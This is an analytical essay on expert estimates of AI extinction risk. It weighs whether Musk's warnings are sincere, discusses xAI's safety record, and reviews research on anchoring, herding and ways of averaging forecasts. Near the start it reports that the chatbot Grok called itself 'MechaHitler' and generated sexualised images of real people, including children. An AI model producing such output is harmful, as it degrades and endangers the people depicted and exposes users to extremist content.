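Musk's lab, xAI, has generally taken less care than other labs, though we might expect it to take more if he fears extinction. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler" (Fortune, 2025). xAI released Grok 4 without the kind of safety report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually publish, and researchers at two of those companies publicly criticised it. xAI published the report in August, along with the finished safety framework it had promised for May. Around the start of 2026, Grok generated sexualised images of real people, including children, and regulators in several countries opened investigations.

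In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had funded ten years earlier, gave xAI a D in its AI Safety Index, while Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+. An offensive chatbot is a long way from an extinction threat, and a young company hurrying to catch up with competitors will make mistakes that older ones have already fixed. But people worried about an AI race object to exactly that hurry. In favour of Musk's sincerity, xAI took on Dan Hendrycks, whose published p(doom) is above 80%, as a safety adviser.

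In July 2026 Musk proposed that leading labs inspect one another's models before release (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). Companies would hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security, and competitors would get a week or two of early access to each new model. The government would step in only if a company flagged a problem that the developer wasn't fixing. Musk wanted this to start "immediately". According to *The Economist*, he would include Chinese labs and have reviewers report dangers to both Washington and Beijing.

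The proposal goes further than anything the industry does now. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but they don't show each other unreleased models. xAI isn't a member of the forum, which is odd given that Musk wants more cooperation. Because xAI is behind, Musk would also learn more from two weeks with his rivals' models than they would from two weeks with his. He told China Media Group that he expected to catch up with the leaders sometime in 2027, so his incentives may soon change. It would be better evidence of his sincerity if he still supported the plan when xAI had the most to lose by sharing its models.

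### His case for building what he fears

Musk defends building AI by arguing that nobody can stop it, so it is better to take part. He told *The Economist* that he had stayed out of AI for a long time and then created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. OpenAI's success, and the founding of Anthropic by people who left it, sped up AI development, which he said he hadn't intended. After that, he said, he could either "be sad about it or join the club". He also told Isaacson that participants might be able to correct the technology's course, which spectators can't do.

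He also thinks xAI has a safer approach. In the Isaacson interview he argued that an AI should seek the truth and be curious about the universe, because a curious machine would find humanity worth preserving. He warned against training a model to accept two contradictory claims as true, and gave the example of HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to take the crew to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them, so it decides to kill them and take their bodies there.

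Musk's approach would have to work very well to justify another competitor. Suppose the risk of extinction is 15% whichever of the existing labs builds the decisive system. Musk's lab has a one in ten chance of building it instead, and his approach would halve the risk. His entry then lowers the overall risk by 0.75 percentage points. But if the extra competition leads the other labs to take less care, and the risk from their systems rises to about 15.8%, the benefit disappears. These figures are invented, but Musk himself says that he founded OpenAI as a safer competitor and ended up accelerating everyone.

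Rogelberg describes the historian Rebecca Charbonneau's criticism that technology leaders who see only limitless prosperity or total collapse ahead use the danger to justify "technological escalation at any cost". On this reading, Musk needs a large risk to explain why his companies matter, and a large chance of abundance to explain why anyone should let them continue. A split of 80 to 20 or 90 to 10 serves both purposes equally well whether or not he believes it.

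His behaviour is also less strange given how he treats risk elsewhere. He has often said that he gave SpaceX and Tesla about a one in ten chance of success when he started. In 赵's account, he told Minton Beddoes that he would board one of his own rockets even if it had a 10 to 20% chance of killing him. Most people who believed his figures would want to stop AI, but Musk might believe them and carry on. In July 2025 he said that even if AI turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it. Unlike a rocket flight he chose to take, however, AI would also put eight billion other people at risk.

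### A habit of bold forecasts

Musk makes striking predictions about many subjects, and the most familiar are his dates for the arrival of self-driving cars. His estimate of extinction risk may therefore come more from habit than from any view of AI.

| Date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | It didn't |
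| April 2019 | Tesla will have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | It had none |
| January 2022 | He would be "shocked" if Teslas weren't driving themselves more safely than people that year | Drivers still had to supervise |
| July 2025 | Tesla's robotaxis will probably serve half the US population by the end of 2025 | They served two areas, with staff in the cars |

His forecasts about AI have slipped in a similar way. In April 2024 he expected AI to surpass human intelligence by the end of 2025 (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). At the trial in spring 2026 he said that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as 2027. In Riyadh he had expected AI to do anything one person can by 2025 or 2026 and to match all humans combined about three years later, which implied a date around 2028 or 2029. By July 2026 his estimate for matching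 all humans was roughly 2031, so the date had slipped by two or three years in 21 months.

All these errors are in the same direction. Musk calls himself "pathologically optimistic", but his optimism has also helped Tesla. It sold customers a self-driving package years before the package worked, and investors valued the company partly on the promise of self-driving. Forecasts of imminent superhuman AI could help xAI raise money in the same way. At the time of the Riyadh conference, xAI was reportedly in talks with investors at a valuation of about $40 billion.

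Musk is wrong about timing more often than about direction. Tesla eventually started a robotaxi service, and SpaceX reuses its boosters. His AI forecasts have also been closer than his forecasts about cars, because AI systems were already solving famous mathematical problems by late 2026. This is a reason to discount his timing more than his general view of where AI is heading. If AI developments typically take twice as long as he predicts, the five to ten years he gave Cruz become ten to twenty.

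Musk has done the same in private. In a February 2016 email that OpenAI later published, he told its founders that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" was rising every year and would probably pass 10% within two or three years. In December 2018, PC Gamer reports, he put the probability that OpenAI would be relevant beside DeepMind, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, at "0%", adding "Not 1%". OpenAI got far more money from Microsoft the next year, so the forecast's condition wasn't met and the forecast can't be tested. But it is hard to see how he could have ruled out even a 1% chance. He was using the number to persuade Altman and Brockman to change course.

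This makes both deliberate exaggeration for the public and careful estimation less likely. Musk uses percentages for emphasis. He described his first published figure as "10% or 20% or something like that", which may mean little more than "probably not, but take it seriously". His moods may also affect his estimates, since he told *The Economist* that AI can take him from "exhilaration to terror" in a day. In the same interview, he predicted that money won't matter within a decade, and he was mocked for it (Fortune, 2026). Few people would treat that forecast as a considered probability, and it isn't obvious why they should treat his extinction estimate differently.

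### Does anti-herding fit?

Anti-herding does not explain Musk's percentage well. His number is ordinary among lab leaders, and he could have said 50% if he wanted to stand out. He stayed close to Hinton's figure, as Trueman's model predicts a forecaster who doubts his own expertise will do. An honest amateur should also stay close to the estimate of someone he knows has studied the question for longer.

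Musk also didn't raise his estimate when researchers went public with double-digit figures in autumn 2026, as someone trying to remain more alarmed than everyone else would have done. He put the risk at 10%, the bottom of his old range.

Musk's business interests explain his cheerfulness in 2026 more simply than a wish to stay different does. He was gloomy in 2014, when few technology executives were, and cheerful in 2026, when many researchers were frightened. Effinger and Polborn's model predicts roughly this pattern for an expert who always takes the opposite side. But SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had just sold shares to the public, and Tesla wants to sell humanoid robots. *The Economist* remarks that his decision to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests". He had also been telling audiences since 2024 that a good outcome was more likely, well before the alarm of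 September 2026.

Exaggeration is more plausible for his timing, which is the unusual part of his prediction to Cruz. But he also gives early dates for cars, robots and Mars, often where nobody is competing with him to make forecasts, so he could give an early date for extinction without a reputational motive.

### How likely is it that he means it?

It is about 85% likely that Musk sincerely believes the chance of AI causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction is at least several per cent. He said so before he had an AI company, repeated the worry in private, paid for safety research and supported a law that would have bound xAI. xAI's poor safety record is the main reason this estimate is not higher. There is perhaps a one in ten chance that he deliberately overstates his estimate of the risk to stand out.

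Musk's stated probability of extinction deserves much less trust than his worry about it. There is perhaps a 25% chance that he has thought through an estimate of literal extinction between 10% and 20% and would defend it against 5% or 30%. There is also about a 75% chance that his business interests have made him sound more cheerful since 2025 than he otherwise would have, which is compatible with sincere fear because he can choose which part of his forecast to emphasize.

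Musk's messages from early 2023 could change this judgement considerably. If he told colleagues that he was signing the pause letter to slow OpenAI down, or that extinction was a useful story for recruiting engineers, his later warnings would look much more like tactics. If xAI gave up a profitable release because a competitor's reviewers had found a serious danger in it, that would be stronger evidence of his sincerity than anything he could say in an interview. An interviewer could learn more about his estimate by asking him for two probabilities, one that everyone dies by a given date and one that people survive but are no longer in control by then.

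## How do extreme estimates shift what others say and believe?

LeCun and Musk can influence other people's estimates whether or not they believe their own. Psychologists and political scientists have studied four ways this might happen, mostly in experiments unrelated to AI. The few studies of AI risk suggest that newcomers to the subject change their minds fairly easily, while people who have already thought about it rarely do.

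### Four ways one estimate can affect another

*Anchoring* is the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward a number they have already encountered. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

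Even absurd numbers can shift people's estimates. In 1997 Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler asked some people whether Gandhi died before or after the age of 9, and asked others the same question about 140. The first group guessed on average that he died at 50, and the second guessed 67. So Yampolskiy's 99.99% might raise a listener's own estimate even if she doesn't find it credible.

Anchoring may also help explain why the Forecasting Research Institute got such different answers when it asked for percentages and when it asked for odds of "1 in X". The public's median estimate of the risk of extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to about 1 in 30 million. But the Institute changed the format and added examples of rare events at the same time, so anchoring may explain only part of the gap.

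The *compromise effect* is people's tendency to choose an option more often when a more extreme one is also available. Itamar Simonson and Tversky reported in 1992 that people split evenly between a $170 camera and a $240 one. When a $470 camera was also on offer, 57% chose the $240 model, which was now in the middle. Similarly, a p(doom) of 10% may look more sensible to someone who has just heard 0% and 99%. But while the middle camera may well suit a shopper's taste, the probability of extinction doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

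The *radical flank effect* is a change in support for moderates caused by a more extreme group on the same side. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested it in 2022 in two online experiments with 2,772 people, who read about factions of the animal-rights or climate movement. When one faction used radical tactics such as destroying property, people supported the moderate faction more because it seemed less radical by comparison. Radical aims alone did not have this effect. A very high p(doom) is more like a radical aim than a radical tactic, so these results give little reason to expect it to increase support for Amodei's 25% estimate, though protesters sabotaging a data centre might.

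People can also learn from someone they respect. In experiments Ilan Yaniv published in 2004, students estimated the dates of historical events, saw another person's estimate and could then revise their own. They gave their own opinion more weight than the other person's, and they gave the other estimate less weight the further it was from their own. People in experiments like this usually move about a third of the way toward the other estimate.

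If listeners discount distant opinions, an expert who wants to alarm them can do better with a moderate estimate than an extreme one. Suppose a listener's estimate is 5%. An expert who says 20% might move her a third of the way there in log-odds, to about 8%. If the expert says 90% instead, she might find it so implausible that she moves only a twentieth of the way, to about 6%.

Anchoring and learning look alike to an observer because both move people towards the number they heard. But learning depends on who gave the number, while anchoring happens even when the number comes from spinning a wheel.

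### What happens when people hear about AI extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments in which 10,800 participants were randomly assigned to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Because the headlines were assigned at random, the increase can be attributed to them. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. But the experiments did not test whether a p(doom) of 20% affects people's views more than one of 0.01%.

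*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* comes closer to testing how an extreme speaker affects an audience. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 and then answered a moderator's objections. Among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event, the mean estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

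Newcomers accounted for much of the rise. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, with an average increase of 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The study had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel they ought to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Soares also co-wrote the study. Still, we would expect this pattern if people learn most from arguments they haven't heard before.

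LeCun faced an audience of this kind at a Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. He and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, while Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended it. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67% of the audience supported the motion beforehand and 33% opposed it. Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% had changed their opinions by the end, which implies a closing vote of about 64 to 36. Global Nerdy, a technology blog, reported a 4% gain for LeCun's side. His side won by either figure, because the side that gains votes wins the debate.

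The victory may not have involved any persuasion. Commenters on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* noted that the voting system failed at the end and that some people may never have emailed their votes. If a fifth of the audience didn't vote again, and four in five of those people had supported the motion instead of the expected two in three, support would have fallen from 67% to 64% without anyone changing their mind. The vote also can't isolate LeCun's effect, because Bengio and Tegmark were trying to persuade the same people. It does show that the debate changed the overall balance only slightly, although 92% of the audience had said at the start that they could change their minds.

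### When sceptics and worried experts exchange arguments

Specialists and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. One objection was that AI was only one of many topics, and that some participants had barely encountered the arguments before.

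The Institute's smaller project in spring 2023 dealt with that objection. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how 11 sceptics and 11 concerned experts spent eight weeks on AI alone, reading, forecasting and talking about it. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned expert 31. The sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

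The revised estimates closed a fifth of the gap in percentage points, but only 8% of it in log-odds. Some of the movement had nothing to do with the discussion. Of the six concerned experts who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The sceptics and the concerned group understood each other well enough to summarise the opposing arguments, and they agreed on a good deal. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The sceptics put the probability of a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

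These results are hard to reconcile with strong anchoring. The sceptics spent weeks hearing estimates 250 times their own and raised theirs by 0.02 percentage points. Anchors probably work best on people who have no view of their own, such as students guessing Gandhi's age.

People did expect to be influenced by their own side. For each group, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether the participants' peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people would take such a change as a sign of surprising new information, though some may just want to agree with their friends. If so, LeCun has more influence on researchers who already share his outlook than on those who fear extinction. He would probably change more minds by announcing that he had become worried than by repeating his current view.

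### Why Hinton says 10 to 20%

Hinton is the clearest example of a prominent person who changed his public estimate because others disagreed. In a 2024 talk, he explained why he usually gives 10 to 20% instead of his own estimate of more than 50%: "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less".

LeCun, Hinton's former postdoctoral researcher, is one of those people. When the *New Statesman* asked Hinton in 2023 for the strongest argument against his own position, he began with LeCun's opinion that it was rubbish, according to Marginal Revolution's *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?* (2023). He then rejected LeCun's view that a system has to act on the physical world to understand it, calling this "awfully tough on astrophysicists", who can't act on black holes. Hinton therefore seems to give some weight to LeCun's conclusion without accepting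 the argument for it.

If his own estimate is 50%, his public one is 14% (the middle of his range in log-odds) and his colleagues' is 5% (the median among researchers), he moved about three-fifths of the way towards his colleagues in log-odds. People in experiments on advice usually move about half as far.

Such an adjustment can be honest if 50% reflects only his private evidence. But Hinton said that he *thinks* one number and *says* another, which is how someone would describe herding. He may not distinguish the two sharply. In June 2025 he called the positions of both LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone, "extreme". He said he would bet on something in between and that his 10 to 20% was "just gut", according to a transcript from The Singju Post.

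His more recent remarks make the number look less like a forecast. After Huang complained that it had no basis in science, Hinton told *The Guardian* in October 2026 that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. According to 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an account of the interview on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he said nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. But a 50% chance would keep people out of the car just as well, so we can't infer from his purpose which number he believes.

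Hinton's timescale has shrunk much more than his estimate of the risk has changed. He told the BBC in September that he once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in 10 or fewer, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026). He still called 10% a reasonable estimate and said 1% would be silly. His earlier figure may have become an anchor for him as well.

Hinton's public estimate already includes a discount for the views of sceptics like LeCun, so averaging it with LeCun's counts the sceptics twice. In log-odds, the average of Hinton's 14% and LeCun's 0.01% is about 0.4%. If Hinton reported his own impression of 50%, the average would be 1%.

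### How two estimates reached the public

Musk's estimate reached *The View* eighteen months after he gave it on Ted Cruz's podcast, and media coverage changed it along the way. TMZ's headline gave the range as 10% to 20%, but the line below it used only the upper end, which makes a better headline: "20% Chance of Killing Us All!!!" Axios also listed Musk at "around 20%" that month. By then, Musk had told *The Economist* only that the risk was not zero, so viewers were hearing an old estimate as though it were news.

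Repeating an estimate is weak evidence that it has changed the speaker's mind. Cruz was speaking during what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes as an online panic, as millions of people discovered that AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at figures such as 10% or 20%. He said his reaction to Musk's estimate was "Holy crap!!!" But in June 2025, three months after he first heard it, he was leading a Senate attempt to discourage states from regulating AI for ten years.

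Estimates can also be repeated as the probability of a different event. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a post about the Munk Debate, originally listed 10 to 50% as one debater's estimate of existential risk. A commenter, apparently Bengio himself, replied that the range was for superhuman AI and that he had got it by asking researchers at a workshop to raise their hands.

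Axios closed its May 2026 interview with LeCun by suggesting that the truth about AI doom and hype may lie "somewhere in the middle". The article doesn't give a probability for either side, so readers had to supply their own. Someone who took the midpoint between 0% for LeCun and Yampolskiy's 99.99% would arrive at about 50%. Using Amodei's 25% instead would give about 12%. LeCun would reject both figures, so the ending may have left readers with a far higher estimate than his.

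Quoting one person from each side also hides how many people agree with each. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various claims. Participants who also read a comment from each side found it harder to tell the claims on which economists largely agreed from those that divided them, even though they could see the exact counts.

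### Why the midpoint is not evidence

Journalists choose LeCun and Yampolskiy because their estimates of extinction risk are far apart, so the gap between the estimates is not evidence of what the actual risk is. By contrast, two thermometers that read 18 and 22 degrees are a good reason to believe that the temperature is about 20, provided that each is equally likely to read too high or too low.

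The midpoint also depends on the scale. Halfway between 0.01% and 20% is 10% in percentage points but 0.5% in log-odds. One careless remark can also move it. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book, says that Hinton, in a video, wrongly put Yudkowsky's confidence in doom at 99.999%. Shendruk lists Yudkowsky as above 95%. The log-odds midpoint between LeCun's 0.01% and Yudkowsky's estimate is 4% if we use 95% and 76% if we use 99.999%, even though the facts about AI are the same in both cases.

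*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the underlying problem with a die. Suppose you know that one face has a star and that three others might have one. The chance of rolling a star is then between one in six and four in six. The midpoint, two and a half in six, can't be the true chance, because each face either has a star or doesn't. The only way to narrow the range is to look at the faces you're unsure about.

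### Which averages can an outlier move?

Someone who wants to summarise expert opinion has better choices than the midpoint, but they react to outliers in different ways. Suppose five experts give 5%, 10%, 10%, 15% and 20%. The mean is the sum divided by five, and the median is the middle value. The geometric mean of odds converts each estimate into odds, multiplies them and takes the fifth root:

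combined odds = (o₁ × o₂ × o₃ × o₄ × o₅)^(1/5)

This is the same as averaging in log-odds and converting back. The table shows what happens when more people join the five.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 12% | 10% | 11% |
| With 0.01% added | 10% | 10% | 3.6% |
| With 14% added | 12.3% | 12% | 11.4% |
| With 99.99% added | 26.7% | 12.5% | about 45% |
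| With 0.01% and 99.99% added | 22.9% | 10% | 18% |

A sceptic can hardly lower the mean, because the other estimates are already close to zero. Even an answer of 0% only brings it down to 10%. A pessimist can give an answer much further from the others and more than double the mean.

The geometric mean gives the sceptic much more influence, but that influence depends on more precision than anyone has. If he raises his estimate from 0.01% to 0.1%, the result rises from 3.6% to 5.2%. If he says exactly zero, the result is zero whatever everyone else thinks.

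Even adding one extreme estimate from each side nearly doubles the mean and raises the geometric mean from 11% to 18%, but it leaves the median unchanged. Both means rise because two opposite extremes pull a low average towards 50%.

The median also removes the reward for exaggerating. A newcomer who wants to raise it would get 12.5% whether they said 15% or 99.99%. With the mean, saying 99.99% instead of 15% would add another 14 points. But using the median also means ignoring an expert whose estimate is far from the others because she knows something they don't.

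All of this matters mainly for short lists like the ones newspapers print. In a survey of 1,321 researchers, no single answer could shift the mean by even a tenth of a percentage point.

### Have LeCun and Musk set the range for everyone else?

LeCun marks the lower end of the range that journalists present, and Hinton takes sceptics like LeCun into account. Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky, not Musk, mark the upper end. As the table shows, a figure of 14% barely moves a group like the one above. Musk cited Hinton when he gave his range, so Hinton seems to have influenced Musk rather than the reverse.

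LeCun's near-zero estimate could plausibly make 5% sound alarmist, or Yudkowsky's much higher one could make 10% sound moderate. People may also get used to large numbers. According to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, people in Silicon Valley trade p(doom) figures "like baseball cards" and forget how alarming even 5% should be. But the evidence for a large effect on researchers' beliefs is poor. Their median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2023 as in 2016, though Musk's warnings and LeCun's dismissals both became famous in that period.

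Extreme speakers may have more effect on what people are willing to say than on what they believe. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors in 37% of their judgements, but only about a quarter as often when one other person gave the right answer. Hubinger posted his estimate of more than 10% in the same month that Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. He may have held that view for years and found it easier to say once a colleague had gone first. LeCun could have the same effect on researchers who privately think the risk is zero. In the contest model, a wider spread of public estimates would also weaken the incentive to exaggerate.

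Researchers could test these possibilities by asking AI experts for a p(doom) after showing some of them LeCun's estimate, some Hinton's, and others the same numbers presented as randomly generated. If the random numbers shifted answers as much as the named estimates did, the cause would be anchoring. If only the named estimates shifted answers, the experts would be learning from LeCun and Hinton or deferring to them. Asking half of each group to answer anonymously and half to sign their answers would show whether the experts had changed their beliefs or only what they were willing to say in public.
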